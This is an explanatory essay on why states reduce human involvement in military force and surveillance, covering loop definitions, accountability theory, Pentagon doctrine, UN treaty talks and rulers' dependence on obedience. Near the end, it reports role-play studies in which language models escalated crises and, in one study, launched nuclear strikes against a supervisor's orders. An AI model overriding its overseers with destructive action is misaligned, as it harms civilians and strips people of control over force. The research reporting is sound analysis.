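# Why states reduce human involvement in the use of force and surveillance, and what this does to democratic accountability

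## Human involvement and democratic accountability defined

A government uses force and watches people through its security apparatus: the armed forces, the police and the intelligence services. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Soldiers fought, police patrolled the streets, clerks kept files, and officers decided whom to shoot at or arrest. Machines now do some of it. Armed drones fly with no crew on board, software sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people.

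Political theorists are interested in human involvement because the people in a security apparatus can refuse orders, go slow, talk to a journalist or give evidence years later. A government that needs fewer of them may find it easier to act without explaining itself. It may also become easier to hold to account, since machines can keep records and don't cover for colleagues. Which of these is right depends a good deal on what "human involvement" and "accountability" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

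### Labour, decision and oversight

People contribute labour, decisions and oversight to state force. Labour is fighting, watching and guarding. Decisions are choices of a target or a suspect. Oversight is checking what others do, stopping it if necessary and investigating it afterwards.

A state can cut one of these and keep the others. A prison governor who replaces the guards on the wall with sensors has cut labour but still decides what happens to a prisoner who climbs it. An air force that lets software draw up the target list while pilots fly the missions has kept its labour but handed part of the decision to software. A government can also abolish a police inspectorate without buying any machines. Saying only that a state has "removed humans" from a task therefore leaves unclear what it has cut.

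### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the decision part as a loop, the cycle of finding a target, choosing to act and acting. A human is in the loop if a person must start each action, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if no person can intervene in time. The Pentagon maintains that it keeps humans in the loop, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, reports that in its April 2026 targeting doctrine the Pentagon anticipates having humans on the loop.

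An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The department calls an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop "operator-supervised". A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, suspects or courses of action, which a person then formally approves.

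Four systems show how far these terms reach.

The first is a remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper. A crew on the ground flies it and fires its missiles, so humans are in the loop and the drone is not an autonomous weapon. The state has saved only the kind of labour that puts a pilot in danger. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, imagines a drone that looks identical but has software that lets it hunt for particular people and fire on them by itself. Because the difference is in the software, an inspector could not tell from the airframe whether a drone is an autonomous weapon.

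A warship's close-in missile defence is a harder case. Horowitz explains that an operator normally identifies the incoming missile or aircraft and fires. When too many arrive at once, the operator switches on an automatic mode in which the computer identifies the targets and fires, and an override switch can stop it. In that mode the system is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop, and more than two dozen militaries have had such systems for years without much protest. How much control the operator has depends on how much time there is to intervene. The Department of Defense requires that the operator of a supervised weapon be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". When a missile is a few seconds away, the operator may not have time to use the override switch, and is then out of the loop for that shot.

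A target-recommendation program keeps a person in the loop by design. The department's definition of a *semi-autonomous* weapon covers software that finds, tracks and ranks possible targets, provided an operator decides which to select. The category stays the same whether the operator studies each proposal for an hour or approves it in seconds. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can reduce the operator's decision to a formality. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) therefore argue that the person must also understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens, be able to step in, and answer for the outcome. This is a much better test of human involvement, but it is also much harder for an outsider to apply.

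The last system is a face-recognition watchlist. Police officers put names and photographs on a list, software compares every passing face with it, and an officer decides whether to stop a person the software has matched. Whether a human is "in the loop" depends on what counts as the action, and for surveillance there are at least two reasonable answers. A human is in the loop if the action is the stop, but if the action is the search, nobody started it, since the software examined thousands of people whom no officer had picked out. The Department of Defense's rules do not cover this case, because they exclude unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon.

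### The argument over what counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons are hard to define mainly because the word "select" is ambiguous. A homing missile finds its own target in the last stage of flight. If that is selection, Horowitz points out, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. The Department of Defense avoids this problem by asking what the operator chose. An operator who sends a missile against a particular flight of enemy aircraft has chosen the target, even if the missile does the final searching. An operator who sends it to look for any aircraft of a certain model has not, because the department does not count a general class of objects as a "specific target group". Israel's Harpy is a missile that loiters over an area until it detects a certain type of radar, then destroys it. Horowitz regards it as arguably an autonomous weapon, but thinks it less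 worrying than a patrolling drone that looks for insurgents, because a radar is easy to recognise and a person decided to launch the missile.

Governments have a stake in how autonomous weapons are defined. A broad definition would cover ship defences that navies rely on, and a narrow one might limit a treaty to weapons that nobody has built. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what the term means. According to Banner and Backbone's press digest *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, the 128 countries in the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in November 2026 to "elaborate" an instrument on such weapons by 2028, after some of them rejected the word "negotiate".

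US policy uses a different phrase. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Department of Defense adopted the phrase in 2012 and kept it in 2023. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association observed that the department had again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) thought it had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. Campaigners would prefer to require "meaningful human control".

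The looser wording has some merit, because a gunner defending a ship against twenty missiles and an officer looking for one man in a city need not exercise the same judgement, and a fixed rule would probably fit one of them badly. Most autonomous weapons, though not ship and base defences like the gunner's, also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before they enter service, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver for urgent military need. Operators also need training and controls they can readily understand. But a legislator who suspects that officers exercised too little judgement has no stated level to compare their conduct with, and the officials who decide what was "appropriate" belong to the department being questioned.

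This describes the January 2023 version of the directive. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill the same month, meant to keep human authority over lethal force. A statute would constrain the department somewhat more, because the department can rewrite its own directive but not an act of Congress.

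### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

In ordinary political speech "accountable" is often just praise for a government that behaves decently. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, gives the word a narrower meaning that an observer can check. Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor might be a minister, a general or a whole agency; the forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or, informally, the press. The relation has four parts:

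- **Information.** The actor has to tell the forum what it did and with what result.
- **Explanation.** The actor has to justify its conduct, and the forum can put questions and challenge the answers.
- **Judgement.** The forum can approve or condemn.
- **Consequence.** The actor may suffer for a bad judgement, through a penalty, a forced resignation or plain public disgrace.

For Bovens, a hearing counts as accountability only if it could lead to consequences, though none need follow. By the same reasoning, a ministry that publishes yearly figures for its drone strikes is transparent, which helps a forum, but it is not accountable until a forum can summon the minister.

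An accountability relation is democratic when it leads back to the citizens. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate to officials and soldiers. Officials and soldiers answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to voters on election day. Democratic accountability is therefore the duty of those who use public power to explain their conduct to citizens or their representatives, who can question, judge and sanction them. Bovens was writing about European officials rather than armies, but nothing in his definition limits it to those officials.

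Democratic accountability is easily confused with three related ideas. The first is legal liability, which concerns whether somebody broke a rule and owes a penalty or compensation. Bovens treats courts as the least ambiguous kind of accountability forum, because they judge by statutes and precedents. But voters can remove a government over a disastrous air strike that was lawful, and a court can convict a sergeant while the minister who set the policy stays in office. If a machine helped cause the harm and no person can fairly be blamed, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, a parliament can still demand to know why the minister bought the machine.

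Military discipline also makes people answer for what they do, but to their superiors. It is part of democratic accountability only if someone at the top of the chain of command answers to an elected body. A dictator's army can have strict discipline without any democratic accountability.

Writing about weapons most often confuses accountability with control before the act, such as orders, budgets, laws and safety catches. Bovens treats accountability as a form of control that works mainly after the fact, though officials who expect hard questions often behave better beforehand. Terms such as "in the loop" describe control before the act. A person in the loop may be anonymous, sworn to secrecy and beyond the reach of any committee, while a commander who switches on a fully autonomous weapon can still face a parliamentary inquiry. Having a person in the loop is therefore neither sufficient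 nor necessary for accountability. Much depends on what that person would have known and whether a forum could have obtained that information.

### Clearing a square

Suppose a government bans a demonstration in its capital, people come anyway, and the interior minister orders the police to clear the square. At least ten groups have to cooperate. Now suppose the ministry acquires face-recognition cameras, drones that can broadcast warnings and release tear gas, and software that plans the whole operation.

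| Who | Contribution | After automation | What they could refuse, leak or testify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior minister | Decision | Stays | Resign rather than give the order; answer parliament's questions |
| Ministry lawyers | Decision | Stay | Decline to sign the ban; leak their advice; testify that the minister heard objections |
| City police chief | Decision, oversight | Stays | Demand the order in writing; testify about who allowed which weapons |
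| Plain-clothes officers who identify organisers | Labour | Mostly go | Leave out a name; warn an organiser; tell a court how the list grew |
| Camera-room staff | Labour | Mostly go | Overlook a face; copy footage for a reporter |
| Squad commanders | Decision, oversight | A few stay | Hold back a charge; repeat what came over the radio |
| Riot officers | Labour | Mostly go | Stand still, call in sick; describe what the crowd was doing |
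| Drivers and dispatchers | Labour | Mostly go | Arrive late; hand over the dispatch log |
| Arrest teams and cell guards | Labour | Stay | Let people go; report injuries |
| Magistrates and police inspectors | Oversight | Stay | Refuse detention; summon witnesses |

Automation removes half of the groups whose cooperation a minister needs, and with them nearly all the people. Refusal here means any failure to carry out an order on grounds of conscience, law or interest, from open disobedience to quiet delay. Quiet refusal depends on many people taking part. A minister can ignore one riot officer who calls in sick, but has to negotiate or give up if a third of them do. After automation, the minister needs the consent of a much smaller group, many of whom owe their posts to the government. Automation also brings in new people, such as drone operators, system administrators and the supplier's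 engineers. Each of them can stop more of the operation than a single riot officer could, but a ministry can vet a few dozen specialists far more closely than it can vet a police force.

The effect on leaks and testimony is more mixed. Removing officers from the square removes hundreds of possible witnesses who could say what the order sounded like and whether the crowd had turned violent. It also adds recordings and command logs, which an administrator can copy in minutes and which do not depend on officers who could coordinate their accounts. A log does not explain why anyone chose to use gas rather than wait, so a forum still needs a person to question. It also needs the power to obtain the log, which the ministry may be the only body to hold.

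Reducing human involvement can also prevent some harmful conduct. Riot officers can beat people without orders, and police can refuse to do their duty for bad reasons, for instance by failing to protect a minority's lawful march. The ban may also be a proper decision by an elected government, upheld in court.

American rules on human involvement would offer little guidance in such a case. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted that the 2023 directive bound only the Department of Defense, and that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

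Refusal and accountability can also fail separately. An officer who refuses to charge a crowd checks the minister before force is used, and this check does not depend on a parliament or any other forum. In a dictatorship, such refusal may be the only check, and automation could remove it without changing democratic accountability, which was already absent. In a democracy, the minister must answer to parliament whether officers or drones cleared the square. Automation weakens parliament's scrutiny if the officers it replaces would have told parliament what happened, but may strengthen it if parliament can get the recordings.

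## Military reasons for using fewer people

Defence ministries give operational reasons for automation, namely winning battles and losing fewer soldiers. Unlike a ruler's fear of disobedience, these reasons would apply even to an army whose troops obeyed every order. They also differ in which human role they put at risk. A general can keep pilots out of danger and still have people make every decision to fire, but can't leave all those decisions to people when there are only ten seconds to shoot down a missile.

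### Speed

A ship's crew may have a minute or less between first seeing a missile that flies just above the waves and being hit, so navies gave their close-in defences an automatic mode. In this mode, no person decides whether to fire, and sometimes no one oversees the system either. It saves little labour because the crew is still on the ship.

Armies now also use speed to justify automating attacks. A rocket launcher that drives off ten minutes after firing will be gone if the other side needs fifteen minutes to find it, approve a strike and send a weapon. Planners call this interval the sensor-to-shooter cycle, and the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 predicts that AI will shorten it, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Speed is a good reason to automate only decisions about incoming weapons and perhaps moving targets, since a fixed target such as a bridge will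 still be there if the decision takes longer.

### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

The weak point of a remotely piloted weapon is its link to the pilot, and both Russia and Ukraine have had to deal with it. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by radio, watching video from its camera. The enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The link tends to fail on the final approach, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes close to the jammers that protect the target. One remedy is software that locks on to the target in the camera's picture and steers the drone the rest of the way. Many drones in the war have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds.

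When software steers a drone only at the end of its flight, the pilot has still chosen the target. If the pilot picked out a particular vehicle, the weapon is only semi-autonomous under the US Department of Defense's test. But if the link has failed, the pilot can no longer call off the attack when a family car pulls up beside the target. An investigator can still ask why the pilot chose that vehicle, but the answer becomes less informative as the distance the software has to cover grows. Over five kilometres, the software may have to search for a target as well as steer towards it, and the pilot has then chosen little more than an area and a type of vehicle.

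An army can counter jamming without making its drones autonomous. Both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming can't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Because the cable adds weight and limits range, the pressure towards autonomy is greatest on longer flights.

A shortage of pilots is another reason to use fewer people per drone. If each drone needs its own pilot, an army that receives drones faster than it can train pilots will leave many drones unused. Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each by hand, according to experts cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but they expect a person to keep making decisions about strikes. Operators still control ground robots during missions.

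By that account, Ukraine is using fewer people but still leaving decisions about force to humans. Those humans may have less time to judge each target, even if nobody orders a change in who decides. A pilot with one drone watches one picture, but if an operator has twelve drones and each finds a possible target in the same minute, the operator has five seconds for each. There is also only one person to question afterwards instead of twelve, and that person will have seen less than twelve pilots would have.

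### Sparing soldiers and saving money

Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Ukraine had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia, so it turned to cheap unmanned machines that could strike from a distance and put fewer aircrew at risk. Using drones takes people out of dangerous places but may only move their work elsewhere, since a remote crew still has to fly the drone. A commander who cares only about protecting troops can keep a person in the loop for every shot. The main worry is an indirect loss of accountability, because voters may follow a war less closely when few of their own soldiers die.

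Drones protect only the side that uses them. Mother Jones cites a UN report that attributed more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes.

Cost and recruitment also lead states to use fewer soldiers, though more slowly. An army has to pay, house and train a soldier in peacetime, and often owes a pension afterwards, while it can store a drone in a warehouse until it is needed. A country with few young people may not be able to enlarge its army at any wage it can afford. This shortage should matter a great deal to South Korea and Japan, which both opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026. But both also develop weapons that use AI, which would explain their position just as well.

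American officials mostly talk about the price of weapons. When the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, he spoke of cheap computing and "low-cost, high-precision strike". Two months later the command's planners listed "winning the cost exchange" among its aims, which usually means making the enemy spend more on stopping a drone than the drone cost to build. Neither aim requires fewer people. The US Army is expanding its career fields for robotics and unmanned systems, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. So far the American programme is adding specialists, and any reduction in soldiers would come later.

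### The rivalry argument

Even if a government finds none of these reasons sufficient, it may still automate because it expects its enemies to. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, based its AI strategy on rivalry. In a memo of 9 January, Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", called military AI a race, and concluded that "speed wins". The April targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

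Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The side that acts faster wins.
2. Waiting for a person's approval makes a force slower.
3. Rivals will stop waiting for approval.
4. Therefore we must stop waiting too.

The faster side nearly always wins a duel between a missile and a ship's defences, but it wins wars much less reliably. Hegseth's planners named their effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows beat a larger French army. France went on to win the Hundred Years' War, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

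"Speed" also has two meanings in these documents. In the doctrine it refers to the minutes between detection and firing, while most of the January memo is about the months between an invention and its use. Hegseth wanted new commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release, and monthly reports on how fast projects were moving. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between what a system does and what its users intend). The memo contains no evidence for that comparison. An army could adopt AI very quickly for logistics, maintenance and intelligence and still require an officer's approval for every strike.

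Human approval can become a bottleneck because an army has automated the other steps in a strike. Suppose a strike takes 40 minutes from detection to impact, and approval takes two of them. Removing approval would save 5% of the time. But if software cuts the other 38 minutes to four, approval takes up a third of the total and becomes the obvious step to cut.

Recent practice suggests that human approval can keep up with a very high rate of strikes, at least when the targets are known in advance. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, citing the Guardian, reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. The Pentagon maintains that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but twenty officers sharing the work around the clock would have almost half an hour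 for each strike. Planners presumably chose many of the targets beforehand, which would have allowed more time. These figures don't show that officers used the time well, and adding officers uses labour that automation was meant to save.

When Pentagon leaders complain about delay, they generally mean administrative processes rather than officers waiting to fire. The "blockers" in the January memo are data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. A November 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons has the same emphasis. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as an attempt to reform lengthy approvals for buying and fielding such weapons. The department's summary, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to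 Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists four barriers: network permissions, radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. It also states that the rules for operational use are unchanged. This evidence is indirect, since procurement memos deal with procurement. Still, if officers waiting to fire were the main source of delay, someone would probably have ordered a remedy.

These memos also affect accountability because they reduce the power of the testers, safety reviewers and lawyers who do oversight. Hegseth created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he calls barriers such as testing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Under the counter-drone memo, an official who denies a request must send written reasons to the task force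 responsible for countering drones. If an official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

Some of these changes are defensible. Repeating a safety review of the same weapon in the same configuration wastes time, and a base under drone attack can't wait months for a network permit. Requiring officials to explain refusals in writing also creates a record that an inspector could use later. But the summary includes no similar requirement for approvals, so refusing a request takes an official more work than approving it.

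No state can be sure whether its rivals will drop human approval, and this uncertainty is a large part of the case for dropping it. Arms control with the Soviet Union relied on things that inspectors could measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used neutron emissions to distinguish the SS-20 missile, which a treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed and which looked identical from outside. There is no equivalent measurement for software, and a rival could remove a human approval step the day after an inspection.

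Military planners who can't verify how much a rival relies on AI tend to assume the worst. A Chinese officer who reads that American doctrine foresees AI initiating actions has a new reason to recommend the same, and an American officer can then cite the Chinese recommendation. Each side may end up giving AI this role mainly because it believed the other would.

The argument that a state must automate its forces because a rival has done so assumes that copying the rival is the best reply, a premise its supporters usually leave unstated. An army can also answer fast automated weapons with decoys, jamming, dispersal or better armour, and it may even gain if the enemy's weapons fire at the wrong things. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch favours a diplomatic answer. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, she says that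 the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions created norms that major powers eventually followed, even though they had objected. That precedent is rather weak here, because neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty, and neither risked losing a war in seconds by going without landmines.

The argument that people are too slow is sound for a ship's defences, and probably for shooting down swarms of drones, because delay in those cases is fatal. Its proponents have not published the evidence needed to extend it to choosing human targets in a city.

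### What Washington has ordered

The January memo set up seven fast-moving projects. One, called Agent Network, develops AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Agent Network is still nominally a decision-support system. Hegseth also told the services that exercises without a meaningful use of AI and autonomy would face a funding review, so officers who prefer the old methods risk losing money for their exercises.

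According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting in the April doctrine describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions", and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human stays in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". Both can be true, since the doctrine's statement about AI initiating actions is a forecast. But the official didn't say which decisions count as critical, and the denial is hard to reconcile with the automatic mode of American ship defences, unless the official did not regard those as AI.

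The same doctrine warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, though it doesn't supply them. Its new material on reducing harm to civilians was published inside the military a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. Several targeting experts hope that more automation would prevent such errors, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Software used this way would add a check without changing who makes the decision.

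The Autonomous Warfare Command is the largest organisational change, and as of early December 2026 it did not yet exist. Earlier in the year Hegseth had promised Congress a "sub-unified command", a body beneath one of the existing combatant commands. On 30 September he announced a full command under a four-star officer, which would join the eleven that the United States already has. Vincent obtained a planning memo of 30 November with these dates:

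- 4 December 2026: guidance to the forces, including on robotics careers.
- 31 December 2026: talks with Congress about the command's powers.
- 7 January 2027: the Pentagon's choice of commander goes to the president.
- 1 October 2027: the command begins limited operations.

Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. According to The National Law Review, however, the president can create the command alone and notify Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the command's special budget and purchasing powers may need a law. A Senate committee has drafted its own version, with narrower purchasing powers. According to the November memo, if Congress passes nothing, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

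Creating the command would not by itself take any decision away from a person. It could make oversight easier, because senators would have one officer to summon about autonomous weapons, while responsibility is now spread across the services. It would also give a four-star general, a staff and a career path to people whose success depends on making weapons more autonomous. If the secretary delegates the powers, senators lose much of their leverage over the terms.

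### What states wanted from a treaty

Bargaining over a treaty text is a somewhat better guide to governments' intentions than speeches, which commit them to little. In bargaining, each government has to decide which words it would refuse to accept.

Most governments wanted rules on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Edwards' *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Many of the states that backed the resolution but not a binding treaty probably want rules without legal force.

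At the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted faster progress. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, arguing that international law already governs warfare, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single objection could block any of these proposals.

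*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night of negotiations. At about two in the morning, it would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions. A group of government experts will now recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats quoted by the Guardian thought the United States had looked for a compromise while Russia stalled.

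In an earlier round of editing, in September, the United States and Russia secured the removal of a draft requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to the Washington Post's account in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The deletion suggests that both governments want to keep the option of removing the human decision. It is better evidence of this than opposition to a treaty, which could have other causes, such as distrust of inspections or a general dislike of legal limits. It doesn't prove that either government has decided to use the option.

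Britain and China took positions that the rivalry argument would not predict. Britain, with France and Germany, proposed negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding, and the Guardian listed all three among the states that opposed new binding law. China, Iran and Ukraine expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. An American planner who assumes that China will reject all limits has to explain China's position, and could do so in two ways. China could expect Russia to block the protocol, and so could support it without expecting to be bound by it. It could also accept a definition so narrow that it covered none of China's own weapons.

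Ukraine has perhaps the most pressing military need for autonomy of any state, yet it did not regard that need as a reason to oppose a protocol. Its army faces the jamming, shortage of pilots and threat of defeat that supposedly make rules too dangerous to accept. Its government may expect a treaty to permit what it already does, or may want to please European allies.

### Why commanders hesitate

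Officers also have reasons to keep people involved, and a commander in the field feels them more strongly than an official who reports each month on the pace of deployment. Commanders plan around weapons that do the same thing each time. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Red Cross contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path anyone can predict. A machine that behaves well in tests but strangely in fog is a problem for the infantry advancing behind it, however accurate it is on average.

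Automated weapons may also hit friendly forces. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot's crew, who had very little time, fired. The case shows why pilots want the operators of such systems to be able to doubt them and to have time to do so, but it doesn't prove that human approval prevents friendly fire, since the crew made the decision to fire.

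Governments worry more about unintended escalation than platoon commanders do. If two navies order their patrol drones to return fire automatically, and one drone malfunctions and shoots, the other side's drones will respond, and ships may be on fire before an admiral hears of it. Waiting for a person to decide gives someone a chance to recognise the mistake.

Research on language models raises a related concern about the advice they might give. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who had five commercial models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Both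 studies used role-play and no military systems, and AI companies have since replaced the models several times, so current models may do better. But a department that wants each new model in service within 30 days of its release gives testers little time to check how it behaves.

The April doctrine holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever automated tool they use. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, says in WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026), "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." Commanders who will have to answer for a weapon's mistakes have good reason to insist that they understand it and can stop it. An easier way to limit their legal exposure is to have a junior officer approve and sign for each of the machine's proposals.

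## The need for obedience as a limit on rulers

Few rulers can count on an army that always obeys. They have to worry that soldiers might refuse to shoot when ordered to, or might turn on them. Political writers have long seen this worry as a protection for everyone else. If they are right, machines that always obey would weaken that protection.

### From La Boétie to robot soldiers

Around 1550 a young Frenchman, Étienne de La Boétie, asked in *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why so many people obey one tyrant. Fear might explain why two men, or possibly ten, submit to one, but the *Discourse* rejects cowardice as an explanation when a million men in a thousand cities do so. La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the power other people give him, and that he would fall without anybody touching him if they stopped serving him. He described a hierarchy that supplies this power, in which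 five or six men have direct access to the tyrant, several hundred profit from knowing them, several thousand hold posts under those, and so on down. The modern edition that opens with Rothbard's *The Political Thought of Étienne de la Boétie* has a heading for this part about "vast networks of corrupted people with an interest in maintaining tyranny".

The Scottish philosopher David Hume shifted the argument from the people to the ruler's guards. He wrote in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects about like animals, but he had to lead the Mamluks, the soldiers who did this for him, by their opinion. This version is more useful for thinking about machines because it requires only that the armed minority think for themselves, not that a whole population rise up.

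Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the idea into practical advice. *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) lists what a ruler draws from other people, including their labour, skills and willingness to punish, and why they supply it, including habit, fear, self-interest and a feeling of duty. A protest movement can try to influence each of these reasons, and Sharp described 198 methods for doing so. Some of them aim directly at soldiers and police. If they refuse orders, the ruler loses the means of punishing others who disobey.

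In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) distinguished power, which people have when they act together, from violence, which depends on tools. She argued that governments have always been so much better armed than crowds that improvements in weapons hardly matter, but that it matters a great deal whether the army and police are prepared to use their weapons. When they aren't, the weapons can change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian Revolution. Even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and informers. Arendt wrote that only robot soldiers could change this, because they would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased.

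She made the remark in passing, in an essay about the student left's admiration for violence. She also quoted someone else's forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was badly wrong. But the worry has lasted, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, still lists the chance that an operator will refuse an unethical order among the limits on traditional weapons.

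The argument is that rulers need many people to obey them, and because those people might refuse, rulers avoid giving orders that would provoke a refusal. If machines replace those people, rulers no longer have to hold back.

### Objections at each step

How many people a ruler needs depends on the order. Arresting two hundred opposition leaders in one night might take a thousand hand-picked officers, while running the ports and railways during a general strike takes a large part of the country. La Boétie wrote as if every order needed that many people. Rulers can also use foreign forces. When the monarchy in Bahrain faced mass protests in 2011, it relied on police recruited abroad, and Saudi troops came in to support it. A ruler may therefore need the obedience of few citizens even without automation, which leaves less for automation to change.

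Soldiers have the power to refuse orders because nobody else can pull the trigger for them, but using that power is dangerous. A soldier who refuses alone may be shot, so each wants to be sure the others will join him before he acts. Officers know this and make it hard for soldiers to find out what the others think. Habit also helps the ruler. La Boétie observed that the first generation under a tyrant submits by force, and that those who come after "obey without regret". By his account, the power to refuse may go unused for centuries.

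Fear of refusal does restrain rulers, but it may only make them generous to their soldiers. Arendt's own example can be read this way. During the strikes and student protests of May 1968, President Charles de Gaulle left Paris to see General Jacques Massu, who commanded the French forces in Germany. Arendt points out that he would not have had to go if commands had been enough, and that he won the army's support with concessions. Within three weeks his government had freed Raoul Salan, a general imprisoned for his part in a 1961 revolt against de Gaulle. Many people suspected that this was the army's condition for supporting him. If so, the army's ability to refuse helped a mutinous general and did nothing for the students. A ruler who worries about refusal can also raise pay, hand businesses to generals or recruit from one loyal region. But some orders are probably so shocking that soldiers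 would refuse them however well they were paid, and fear of refusal does restrain rulers from giving those orders.

A tyrant who relies on machines still needs people to build, program and repair them. Berkowitz raises this point in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) and answers that an electrician in a violent state can justify doing his job far more easily than a soldier who arrests and kills dissenters. That seems right about electricians, but less obviously right about a programmer who writes the rule for when to fire on a crowd.

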